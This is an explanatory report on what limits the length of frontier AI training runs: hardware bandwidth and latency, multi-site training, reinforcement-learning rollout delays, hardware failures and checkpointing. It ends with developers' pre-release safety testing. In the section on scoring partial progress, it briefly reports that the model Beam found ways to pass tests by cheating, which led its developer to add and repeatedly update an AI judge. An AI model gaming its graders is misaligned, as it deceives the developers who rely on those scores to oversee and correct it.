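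The 20 days are only a rough guide, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas place the limits to within one or two orders of magnitude of compute. The duration changes with the square root of the error in compute, so a tenfold error changes it about threefold and a hundredfold error changes it tenfold.

### What would move the limits

Better hardware would help most if it reduced delays and increased bandwidth together. The next table lists the simulated limits for dense models and the result of the same square-root calculation for each.

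| H100 cluster | Largest efficient run in three months | Shortest efficient run of $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP | 20 days |
| All delays cut tenfold | $1 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP | 9 days |
| Fastest links between all GPUs | $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP | 4.6 days |
| Both changes | $5 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP | 10 hours |

Latency may not fall more than tenfold without a very different kind of technology. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article about the same research, notes that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware measure since 2017.

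Larger batches could matter more than either change, and they need no new hardware. In the main simulations, tenfold more compute allows a batch only about 1.5 times as large. DeepSeek's researchers reported faster growth, about 2.1 times for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the efficiency limit for three-month runs rises from $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. The latency limit also rises, because larger batches mean fewer steps.

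Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the higher figure rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were trained on more data than the usual rule recommends. Epoch AI also tried a version of the power law based on training tokens, which implies growth of about 1.7 times and moves the efficiency limit to about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. *Power Lines* supports this middle case, although its experiments were far below that scale.

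Beam shows that developers already use batches much larger than the 4 million tokens assumed in the latency calculation. If a dense $10^{27}$ FLOP run could use batches of 50 million tokens as effectively, its shortest efficient duration would fall from 20 days to less than two. The developer would need about 18 million H100-class chips to run that fast, so chip supply would probably be the tighter limit.

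A mixture of experts is harder to divide among chips because each expert processes only part of the batch. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, such a model permits larger efficient runs only if its batch can grow by more than the square root of its sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters. Beam's ratio is 21, so its batch would have to be more than about 4.6 times as large. Its batch is more than 12 times the 4 million that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, though that doesn't show how much of the increase is due to the experts.

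Making models wider and shallower would also lower the latency floor. Halving the number of layers would halve the floor, if the model learned as well as before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality the model would lose.

A real H100 cluster would probably be slower than a simulated one with the same batch size and number of layers, because the simulations leave out several things that slow real runs down. Most importantly, the simulated GPUs never fail, whereas a real cluster with a million of them would have frequent failures. The simulations also ignore the arithmetic and traffic of comparing tokens in the attention layers. They send each token to one expert and give all experts equal work, while Beam sends each token to eight experts.

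### What newer hardware has changed

Nvidia's recent racks connect many more GPUs with fast links. Each of Beam's racks connected 72, compared with eight in each group in the simulated H100 clusters. But the connections between Beam's racks ran at 400 gigabits per second per GPU, no faster than those between the H100 groups. Nvidia now offers connections that run at 800 gigabits per second per GPU.

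Higher bandwidth between groups can make a large difference. In one of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates, when H100 groups had 4.5 times as much bandwidth between them, latency replaced data movement as the limit on efficiency. The latency limit was about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP for a three-month run, which corresponds to a little under two days for a $10^{27}$ FLOP run.

In published tests of the new racks, GPUs lost little speed as clusters grew. Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 with 256 and then 1,024 GPUs, and each GPU kept 98.5% of its speed. Fan and colleagues, also at Nvidia, trained a model with 2 trillion parameters and kept 98% of the speed per GPU when they went from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs.

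The result with 12,288 GPUs is an example of weak scaling, in which the work per step grows with the number of chips. It shows that the network could handle the larger cluster, but not that three times as many GPUs would finish a given run in a third of the time. For that, the model would also have to learn as much from each token with the larger batches.

Benchmarks with a fixed target come closer to measuring this. In MLPerf Training v6.0, an industry speed test, CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. But even at their full 16-bit speed, the chips would have done less than 0.1% of the arithmetic in Beam's pretraining in that time. Such a short run gives little evidence of how large a batch remains useful over weeks of training.

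Software also affects how much of the new bandwidth a developer can use. Fan and colleagues' program fetches the parameters for each multiplication separately, early enough that the chips don't have to wait for them but late enough to save memory. On 256 to 1,024 GPUs, it trained three models 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as Megatron-FSDP, an existing program that also divides the parameters among the chips.

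### Training across several sites

When one site can't supply enough chips or power, a developer can spread the run over several data centres. The links between them are usually much slower than those inside a cluster. Ordinary data parallelism has to send gradients over these links at every step.

Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, and two sites share a link of one terabit per second. Sending one full set of gradients or parameters between them would take 8 seconds. Beam's steps averaged 2.8 seconds, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

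DiLoCo reduces this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine the changes in their parameters and continue from the result. If they do this every 100 steps, the 8 seconds of traffic occur only once in about 280 seconds of training. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids a burst of traffic by sending different parts of the model at different times, and the chips can keep training during the transfer.

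In both versions, fast sites still have to wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by researchers at Google, removes that requirement. A central program collects updates from the sites that are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data, while the others catch up later. The researchers tested this mainly as protection against hardware failures, but it also suits sites with different chips or unreliable connections. They report that dense models and mixtures of experts trained this way did about as well as those trained with ordinary data parallelism. Their experiments used thousands of physical chips, far fewer than a $10^{27}$ FLOP run would need.

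The limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated also don't apply to training with infrequent communication. They assumed that every step starts from one shared set of parameters, but DiLoCo lets the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. If four sites each process a quarter of the data, each can take a quarter of the steps without using a larger batch. The run takes a quarter of the time only if the combined model learns as much from each token as a single copy would.

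## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

The text for pretraining exists before the run begins, so a developer can divide it among many chips. In RL, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, and the developer usually has to wait for an attempt to end before scoring it. If an attempt takes eight hours because software has to compile or a laboratory sample has to grow, adding chips does not shorten it.

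These waits matter more now that RL takes up a larger share of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL for R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Beam's four weeks of RL on about 10,500 GPUs used roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as its pretraining.

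### The training loop

The current model first attempts a batch of tasks. A grader then scores each rollout (one complete attempt), for example by running tests on the code the model wrote. Training machines use the scores to adjust the model's parameters and send the updated model to the machines that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

In GRPO, the method that Reflection adapted for Beam, the model attempts each task several times. A rollout with a score of $R_i$ then gets an advantage of

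$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

A positive advantage makes the choices in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight rollouts succeed and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Reflection therefore looked for tasks that Beam could solve only some of the time. It started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

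The pace of the loop depends on how long a rollout takes, and an agent's steps can't run in parallel. The agent writes a command, waits for a program to run it, reads the output and then decides what to do next. If a rollout takes 100 steps, each with 6 seconds of writing and 20 seconds of waiting, it lasts about 43 minutes. Chips that let the model write twice as fast would save only five minutes.

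### What Beam's run implies for longer tasks

If $n$ rollouts last $T$ hours on average and $c$ of them run at once, producing them all takes

$$\frac{nT}{c}\ \text{hours}$$

Reflection reports over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, with 110,000 running at once. These figures imply that the average rollout lasted at most about 44 minutes, assuming 110,000 were always running. In another passage, Reflection counts more than 80 million rollouts in the main production jobs and reaches 100 million only by adding preparatory tests and the later merger of Beam's two branches. With 80 million rollouts, the calculated limit would be about 55 minutes.

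The true average was probably lower than either figure. Half of the rollouts finished within about 12 minutes and only about 2% took longer than an hour, so many slots were probably empty for part of the run.

If each rollout took eight hours, running 100 million of them in the same 110,000 slots would take about 300 days, not counting breakdowns or pauses for safety reasons. Finishing in four weeks would take about 1.2 million slots. The developer might not need 11 times as many GPUs, because an agent doesn't use them for arithmetic while it waits for a program. But waiting agents can still take up capacity, as they did when Reflection kept their places reserved while their tools ran.

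This comparison assumes that a developer needs as many long rollouts as short ones. The developer might need fewer, because a long rollout contains more decisions to learn from, or more, because a single score after eight hours shows little about which decisions were good.

### Training without waiting for the slowest rollouts

In the simplest form of RL, the machines finish a whole batch of rollouts before updating the model. A few slow rollouts then leave many machines idle, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In about a fifth of Beam's training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. If the machines had waited for these rollouts, the average step would have lasted at least 1.2 hours, and a thousand steps would have taken at least 50 days.

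Reflection avoided this with asynchronous training. Up to 8,576 GPUs generated rollouts while up to 1,920 others updated Beam with whichever rollouts were finished. Sending out each new version took 12 seconds, and unfinished rollouts continued under the new version, so a long rollout could begin with one version and end with another.

The drawback is that the model learns from older versions' choices, which it might no longer make. Researchers call such data stale. In Beam's run, tokens were five versions old on average. The probability the newer version gave a token differed from the older version's by less than 1% on average, so most of the data was still close to what the newer version would produce.

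Long tasks are well above the average, though. If each update used 4,096 rollouts, as in the later merger, 80 million rollouts would give about one update every two minutes. A six-hour rollout would then span about 170 versions of the model. Reflection set no hard limit on the age of its data, so it could still train on such rollouts.

A developer that does set a limit faces a minimum training time. Suppose every rollout takes $T$ hours and the developer rejects any that began more than $k$ updates ago. The developer can then update the model at most $k$ times during a rollout, so $U$ updates take at least $UT/k$ hours, however many chips are available. The table shows this minimum for 4,096 updates with eight-hour rollouts.

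| Oldest rollouts allowed | Minimum duration |
|---|---|
| 4 updates | 341 days |
| 8 updates | 171 days |
| 32 updates | 43 days |
| 1,024 updates | 32 hours |

If short tasks are mixed in, they can supply some of the updates while the long ones run.

### How stale can the data be?

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and got the best results with a limit of eight updates. The main run in *RLAX* (2025) used a larger limit, accepting data up to 32 versions old without learning more slowly per step. But very stale data did slow learning in a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten samples. The right limit depends on the model and tasks, so the developer has to find it by experiment before the full run.

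Other tests showed more harm. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell with every algorithm when the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) reports that staler data made training less stable and reduced the model's exploration of alternatives.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went much further and made 1,024 updates from each batch. To see why this usually fails, consider the ratio

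$$\rho = \frac{\text{token's probability under the current model}}{\text{its probability under the version that wrote it}}$$

GRPO normally limits the influence of tokens whose ratio falls outside 0.8 to 1.2. With very old data, this limit affects so many tokens that the model stops improving early. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to 0 to 5, the model learned quickly, then collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to rollouts with below-average scores. Once the current model is very unlikely to write some early token in a rollout, it would rarely reach the situation in which the later tokens were written. The software still made large adjustments for those later tokens. Training became stable when the researchers ignored such rollouts.

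With this change, 4,096 updates needed only four rounds of rollouts instead of the usual 1,024. Training was about 1.5 times as fast on average, and accuracy matched or exceeded standard GRPO for four of the five models. Most of the saving came from switching less often between generating rollouts and updating the model. With eight-hour rollouts the saving could be far larger, as the last row of the table suggests. But the evidence comes from mathematics problems, which need no slow tools. Using only four rounds also leaves few chances to collect rollouts from an updated model, and this might matter more in long tasks.

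Some of the delay comes after a rollout has finished. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time a rollout spends running from the time it spends waiting for the trainer. GRPO adds to the waiting because it has to compare a group of rollouts of the same task. In Beam's run, the largest source of staleness was the difference in age between rollouts in the same group.

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using only one rollout per task and comparing it with the rest of the batch. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way remained stable for 1,450 updates on data from eight model versions earlier. With the same data and lag, the method scored within half a point of one that compares groups of rollouts. If the result also holds for much larger models and longer tasks, a developer could stop waiting for groups with little loss in performance.

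Discarding the stalest data may remove the tasks the model most needs to practise, because harder problems tend to take longer. If the data is kept, correcting for staleness can give a few old rollouts so much weight that the updates become noisy, according to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026).

### How gains grow with compute

The length of an RL run also depends on how much improvement the developer wants. Khatri and colleagues found that the score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

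$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C$ is the compute used so far and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of its possible gain. If $B$ is 1, tripling the compute from there brings the model to 75% of the gain, and tripling it again brings it to 90%.

They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its results up to 100,000. They found that the ceiling depends on the method. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in small tests had lower ceilings, so a developer that relies only on very short tests may choose the wrong method. Beam's run used about 70 times as many GPU-hours as their largest run, so the curve's accuracy at that scale is uncertain.

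Predictions are also less reliable outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The predictions held up well for mathematics but less consistently for coding and planning.

Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with one that keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable during the first 200 steps. Later, the model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the logarithmic curve, while the one trained on mathematics and coding began to level off. So although Beam's scores had not leveled off, they don't show how much more it would have gained from a longer run.

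### Ways to avoid long waits

A developer can run more attempts in parallel, but only while it has enough machines to serve them. When Reflection exceeded that capacity in a test, each attempt became slower and total output did not rise. More attempts per update give a more precise estimate of how to change the model, but the benefit eventually diminishes, as it does with larger pretraining batches.

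Some of the waiting within a rollout is avoidable. Reflection's test environments loaded only the parts of a software image that a task needed and could fetch packages from local copies instead of the public internet. Its scoring favoured shorter answers among equally correct ones. Reflection also set a deadline for each type of task and discarded rollouts that missed it. This stopped rollouts from running indefinitely, but Beam learned nothing from the discarded ones.

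Scoring partial progress would let a model learn from the first hour of an eight-hour task before the task ends. An agent repairing a program could earn some credit for reproducing the fault and more for fixing it. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) takes a related approach to long tasks, enriching the feedback that the environment gives the agent. But a model scored on partial progress may learn to collect credit without finishing the task. Even with tests of the finished work, Reflection had to add an AI judge to catch solutions that passed by cheating, and it updated the judge's instructions as Beam found new ways to cheat.

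For laboratory work, a simulator could replace a day-long reaction with a minute of computation. The model could then practise many times a day, but it would also learn the simulator's errors, so the developer would still need some real experiments to check whether the skill works outside the simulator.

### Does practice on short tasks carry over?

The largest saving would come from training a model on short tasks and having the skill carry over to long ones. *h1* (2025) joined short problems into chains and gradually made the chains longer. The model became better at long reasoning problems, including kinds it had not practised. But none of these problems required hours of building software or waiting for results.

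*KLong* (Sung, Zhang and Hooi, 2026) studied tasks closer to real research. The model first imitated thousands of long rollouts from a stronger model, then went through several stages of RL with increasingly long time limits. With 106 billion parameters, it beat Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion, by 11.28% on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers. It also improved on other software and machine-learning tests. This is good evidence that a developer can start RL with short time limits, but not that it can do without long ones, because the model had already learned from long rollouts and its later RL stages allowed more time.

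Transfer between subjects is also uneven. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and the models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. This may be partly because RL changes which strategies a model prefers. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question, down from 3.24. A strategy that works well in a ten-minute task could work poorly in one that takes a day.

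Beam's results are more encouraging. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the way through its RL run, although it had not yet trained on any search tasks. This shows transfer from one subject to another, but does not show transfer from short tasks to long ones.

Even imperfect transfer could eliminate most of the rollout time. Suppose that only 1% of the 100 million rollouts had to last eight hours. With 110,000 slots, these one million rollouts would take about three days, compared with 300 days if all 100 million lasted eight hours. They would take about ten days if each update used 4,096 of them and the developer rejected any that had begun more than eight updates earlier.

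## Hardware failures and lost training time

Failures and slow restarts stretched Beam's pretraining from 13.3 to 20.2 days. Forecasters can estimate goodput for the run-length formula from how often a cluster fails and how long it takes to recover.

### Why one failure stops the whole run

In ordinary training, each GPU depends on results from the others at every step, so when one fails, the rest stall. Nvidia's standard communication software times out after ten minutes by default, according to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The developer then usually has to stop every process, find a replacement machine, rebuild the connections and load the last checkpoint.

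In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) crashed one worker in a cluster of eight older GPUs under different ways of dividing the work. Six configurations stopped completely. Training continued in a design where workers send updates to a server without waiting for one another, and in one where each worker averages its parameters with its neighbours'. The second design processed 17.9% more data per second after losing a worker, but the model learned no faster.

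Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable to hardware failures because the machines that generate rollouts don't have to stay synchronized. In Beam's RL run, Reflection could replace failed rollout machines while training continued. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 99 failures in that deployment, 89 of which the software resolved automatically. Only about 16% of failures affected the training machines and forced a full restart, roughly once every 42 hours.

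### From one chip's failure rate to the cluster's

If chips fail independently and any failure stops the run, the average time between failures is

$$M_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{M_{\text{chip}}}{N}$$

for a cluster of $N$ chips. A chip that fails once in 40,000 hours seems reliable, but 10,000 of them stop a run every four hours.

Beam's pretraining run had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about one every 5.1 hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 19 minutes, and the example run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, which uses 200,000 chips, would stop about every 9 minutes.

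Meta's Llama 3 is the usual reference point from 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Meta still kept effective training time above 90% and had fewer failures per GPU than Beam did.

The next table also applies the rule to other jobs. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's figure for jobs with 1,024 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs, of which 480 trained the model at a time. The figure for 32,000 GPUs comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, and assumes eight GPUs per server.

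| Training job | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Same rate at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | 8,000 | 5 minutes |
| Lablup's study, 480 GPUs | 56.2 hours | 27,000 | 16 minutes |
| Beam, 6,144 GPUs | 5.1 hours | 31,000 | 19 minutes |
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 50 minutes |

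The projections in the last column differ tenfold, so one job's failure rate doesn't reliably predict another's. Meta's smallest jobs failed most often per GPU, perhaps because developers give their largest runs the healthiest machines and the most attention. But larger clusters aren't always more reliable per chip. For about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes, close to the projection from Beam and much shorter than the 50 minutes projected from Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

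The rule also leaves out failures that hit many chips at once. Several power failures took down Beam's entire fleet, and a login credential that expired mid-run crashed the job without any hardware fault.

### Where Beam's lost days went

After a typical failure, Beam's cluster took 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step. Detecting the failure, shutting down and assigning machines took 5.5 minutes, and restarting the training program took the other 4.2. Reflection kept two spare machines in each rack so that the main run didn't have to wait for repairs. The spares ran less important jobs until the main run needed them.

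The cluster saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 12 minutes. A failure at a random moment would destroy about six minutes of work on average. Adding the restart time brings the loss to about 16 minutes per failure, or 1.1 days for all 103 failures.

Yet Beam's overall goodput of 77.0% means the run lost about 4.6 days. (If Reflection counted its other use of the cluster as lost time, failures account for only 3.3 of those days.) Ordinary restarts explain only a quarter to a third of the loss, and longer outages probably explain most of the rest. Besides the power failures, the shared storage system slowed down or became unreachable several times. A bug in the communication software also hid some network-card faults, which left the job hanging until a monitoring program killed it. Multiplying the median recovery time by the number of failures would have badly underestimated the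 lost time.

After a restart, the cluster took a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of its full speed and 50 minutes to regain 95%. Nineteen times, it crashed again before it had finished speeding up. Reflection counts this slow running against utilisation rather than goodput, because the developer keeps the training steps completed during it. If slow running explains the whole difference between the steady utilisation of 21% and the average of 18%, it added another 2.2 days to the training time.

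| Part of the 20.2 days | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Training at full speed | 13.3 days |
| Extra time from slow running after restarts | 2.2 days |
| Typical restarts and repeated steps | 1.1 days |
| Other lost time, probably long outages | 3.5 days |

Reflection concluded that the number of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its own training software, so it concentrated on reducing the training time lost to each one. The fixes that raised goodput to 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps included better hardware checks, different alert thresholds and a new checkpoint schedule.

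The improvement is large, but the final stretch lasted only 3.4 days, so one 12-hour outage would have brought its goodput below 80%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, which is stronger evidence that goodput can stay high.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that a failure destroys, but saving can interrupt training. Let $\delta$ be the length of the pause for each save, $T$ the time between saves and $M$ the time between failures. Saving takes a share $\delta/T$ of the run. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a share $T/2M$. The total is

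$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives the Young–Daly formula:

$$T_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

Lablup applied it to the 504-GPU cluster, which trained a Korean language model in late 2025. Each save took about 18 seconds during the main phase, and the run failed every 56.2 hours on average. The best interval was

$$\sqrt{2 \times 18 \times 202{,}320} \approx 2{,}700\ \text{seconds}$$

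or 45 minutes. The operators actually saved every 133.5 minutes, so saves and repeated work together cost 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. In a 60-day run, the difference would be about half a day.

The formula assumes that failures are random, which was only partly true here because operators sometimes deliberately stopped a run just after a save. Even so, the 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours each, close to the predicted 1.1 hours, which is half the interval between saves.

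Reloading took 33 minutes on average, about ten minutes longer than the average loss of training time would have been with well-spaced checkpoints. Lablup found that requests to the storage system were queueing, and the system delivered only 21.5% of its maximum read speed. A faster network connection alone would probably not have helped much.

Automatic restarts helped when no engineer was available. The four successful automatic recoveries had a median downtime of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for 17 manual ones, though four cases are too few for a firm comparison. The software couldn't repair underlying faults, and in one case it restarted the job 30 times without success.

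A much larger cluster would need to save far more often. With an 18-second pause for each save and a failure every 19 minutes, the best interval between saves is 3.4 minutes, but saves and repeated work would still take up about 18% of the run. A one-second pause would reduce that to about 4%. Reflection kept the pause short by copying Beam's state into ordinary memory while training continued, and a separate program then wrote it to storage. Each pretraining checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes, so storage and network speed still limited how often Reflection could save.

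### Recovery on 100,000 GPUs

Beam's recovery methods would not work on 100,000 GPUs if each chip failed at the same rate. A failure would occur about every 19 minutes, and the cluster would lose about 16 of those minutes and run slowly for the other three. On 200,000 GPUs, a typical restart would take longer than the average time between failures.

Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. In Meta's tests, connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues say a full recovery can take up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes and each recovery took 10, only 8 minutes out of every 18, or 44%, would be left for training.

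One solution is to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs and give each group a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue training with less data per step. The returning group copies the current parameters from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero while it does so. When the groups next combine their gradients, they all apply the same update, so their parameters match again.

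In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the share of time spent on useful training would rise to 80%. A run that needs 60 days of useful training would then take 75 days instead of 136. They measured the stall at full scale but tested the effect on the model with only 256 GPUs. In that smaller test, the failures caused some variation during training but no significant loss of quality.

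#### Restarting in seconds

Zhao and colleagues kept the full restart but made it much faster. Their system, FFTrainer, saves a checkpoint after every training step. Many GPUs hold identical data, so FFTrainer backs up only the parts that have no other copy, sending them to a neighbouring machine's memory when the training network is idle. Every worker sends a signal to a central controller each second, so the controller can detect a failure without waiting for the usual timeout. Replacement machines already have the software installed, and they load the model while rebuilding their connections.

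On 128 consumer GPUs, recovery took 29 seconds, compared with 994 seconds for an earlier system called Gemini. Saving after every step slowed training by less than 3%. Gemini spent 813 of its 994 seconds preparing the software on the new machine, so a developer that already has the software in place would gain much less. Beam's median restart took 582 seconds on a cluster 48 times as large.

The results for larger clusters are calculations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that failures every two to six hours would reduce utilisation by no more than 0.27%. They also connected 32,768 workers to the controller, but these workers had no GPUs and did not train a model. Nobody has shown that a real cluster of 100,000 GPUs could recover in 29 seconds, but if it could, and it failed every 19 minutes, restarts would take about 2.5% of its time.

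#### Letting groups run independently

Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's method for training on loosely connected groups of chips, keeps healthy groups running when others fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tests it with simulated failures, at an average of one per chip per year. The table gives the simulated goodput.

| Simulated chips | One group that needs every chip | One group that can continue with fewer chips | Eight independent groups |
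|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Eight groups totaling 1.2 million chips lose the same share of training time to hardware failures as one group of 150,000, because each group has 150,000 chips and stops only for its own failures.

The simulation assumes a high failure rate, about 3.6 times Beam's per chip. But it also assumes that a cluster can rearrange itself in tens of seconds, far less time than Beam's restart took. Slower recovery would lower the goodput figures.

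The researchers tested whether the method harms the model by training real models and removing part of the work whenever a simulated chip failed. With failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for ordinary training. On image tests it scored 58.6, compared with 59.4. A mixture of experts with 2.8 billion active parameters also did about as well as one trained without failures. Beam has more than eight times as many active parameters, so the method's effect on a frontier model is still uncertain.

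### Slow machines

A slow machine can delay a synchronised run as much as a failed one, and it is harder to find because it may not report an error. The developer doesn't lose any training steps, so the delay lowers utilisation but does not change goodput.

Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow machines, and those jobs took about 35% longer on average. Another study found slowdowns in 42.5% of jobs and a loss of 10.4% of all GPU-hours. It attributed the slowdowns mainly to uneven division of the work rather than faulty hardware, so replacing machines would not fix most of them. On Lablup's own cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large jobs. Operators had excluded some machines because they seemed slow, which they could detect only by comparing the speed of different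 sessions.

Network slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*. Restarting without the slow part may lose more time than waiting. Beam's typical restart lost about 45 minutes of progress, counting repeated steps and slow running afterwards. A fault that halves a run's speed would take 90 minutes to lose that much, and one that slows the run by 10% would take seven and a half hours.

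A developer could also route traffic around the slow connection. Ferrero and colleagues built software that measures the speed of each path during training and changes the communication plan when one slows down. On eight real GPUs, it switched plans in about 12 milliseconds without stopping the job. Their largest speedup, 4.99 times, comes from simulations of larger clusters with degraded links.

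### Errors that give no warning

Some faulty chips produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), it caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training, or about six in 54 days, and appeared every week or two while Google trained Gemini. These figures exclude undetected corruption.

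Silent corruption can waste far more time than a crash. In Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

A model's error often doesn't show that faulty hardware has affected its training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on machines known to be faulty. During pretraining, the error stayed similar while the parameters drifted apart. Drift alone doesn't prove that a model is worse, since different parameters can work equally well. In later fine-tuning, most faulty machines produced models of similar quality, but some caused sudden jumps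 in the error, which in a few cases ruined the model.

A visible jump doesn't prove lasting harm. In *LLM-PRISM* (2026), some models with simulated permanent faults recovered after isolated spikes, while others settled at a higher error without obvious warning. *TrainSDC* (2026) likewise notes that a large immediate disturbance can fade, but some faults bias later updates and leave permanent damage.

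If a fault begins three days before anyone notices it, every checkpoint from those days may be corrupted. The developer may have to return to an older one and lose three days of training, plus the time spent finding the faulty machine. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help in this case. The developer needs to keep old ones, but keeping all of Beam's checkpoints would have taken up to about 0.9 petabytes of storage a day.

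Detecting the fault immediately would reduce the lost work to one training step. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) check each update for signs of corruption and repeat the latest step if they find any. This worked in tests with artificial faults on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A permanently faulty chip could make the same mistake again, so the developer would still have to find and remove it.

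Meta looks for such chips by running the same short training job several times on each suspect machine and checking that the results are identical. The job has to use slower calculation methods that always give the same answer, so it suits testing suspect machines but not the main training run. Reflection stress-tests every repaired machine for 2 to 2.5 hours before it rejoins the cluster, and the main run can continue on a spare machine in the meantime.

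## The developer's own reliability and safety tests

When training ends, a developer knows how well its model does on the tasks it was trained on but much less about how it behaves elsewhere, so it tests the model before its own staff rely on it and again before release. With enough machines, testing may take only days if the model passes at the first attempt, but in 2026 developers could not safely assume that it would. Between July and October OpenAI twice stopped important training, for about 25 days in total, and scrapped a model it had planned to release in October.

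### What the developer looks for

OpenAI changes its precautions as more people get to use a model, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated system that limits what the model can reach. For internal use, it tests the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) and monitors it closely. For release, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

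The table shows four of the main checks, with examples from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The examples come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model.

| Check | Example | Can it start before training ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model cause severe harm? | Attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | Yes, but a low score may not hold for the final model |
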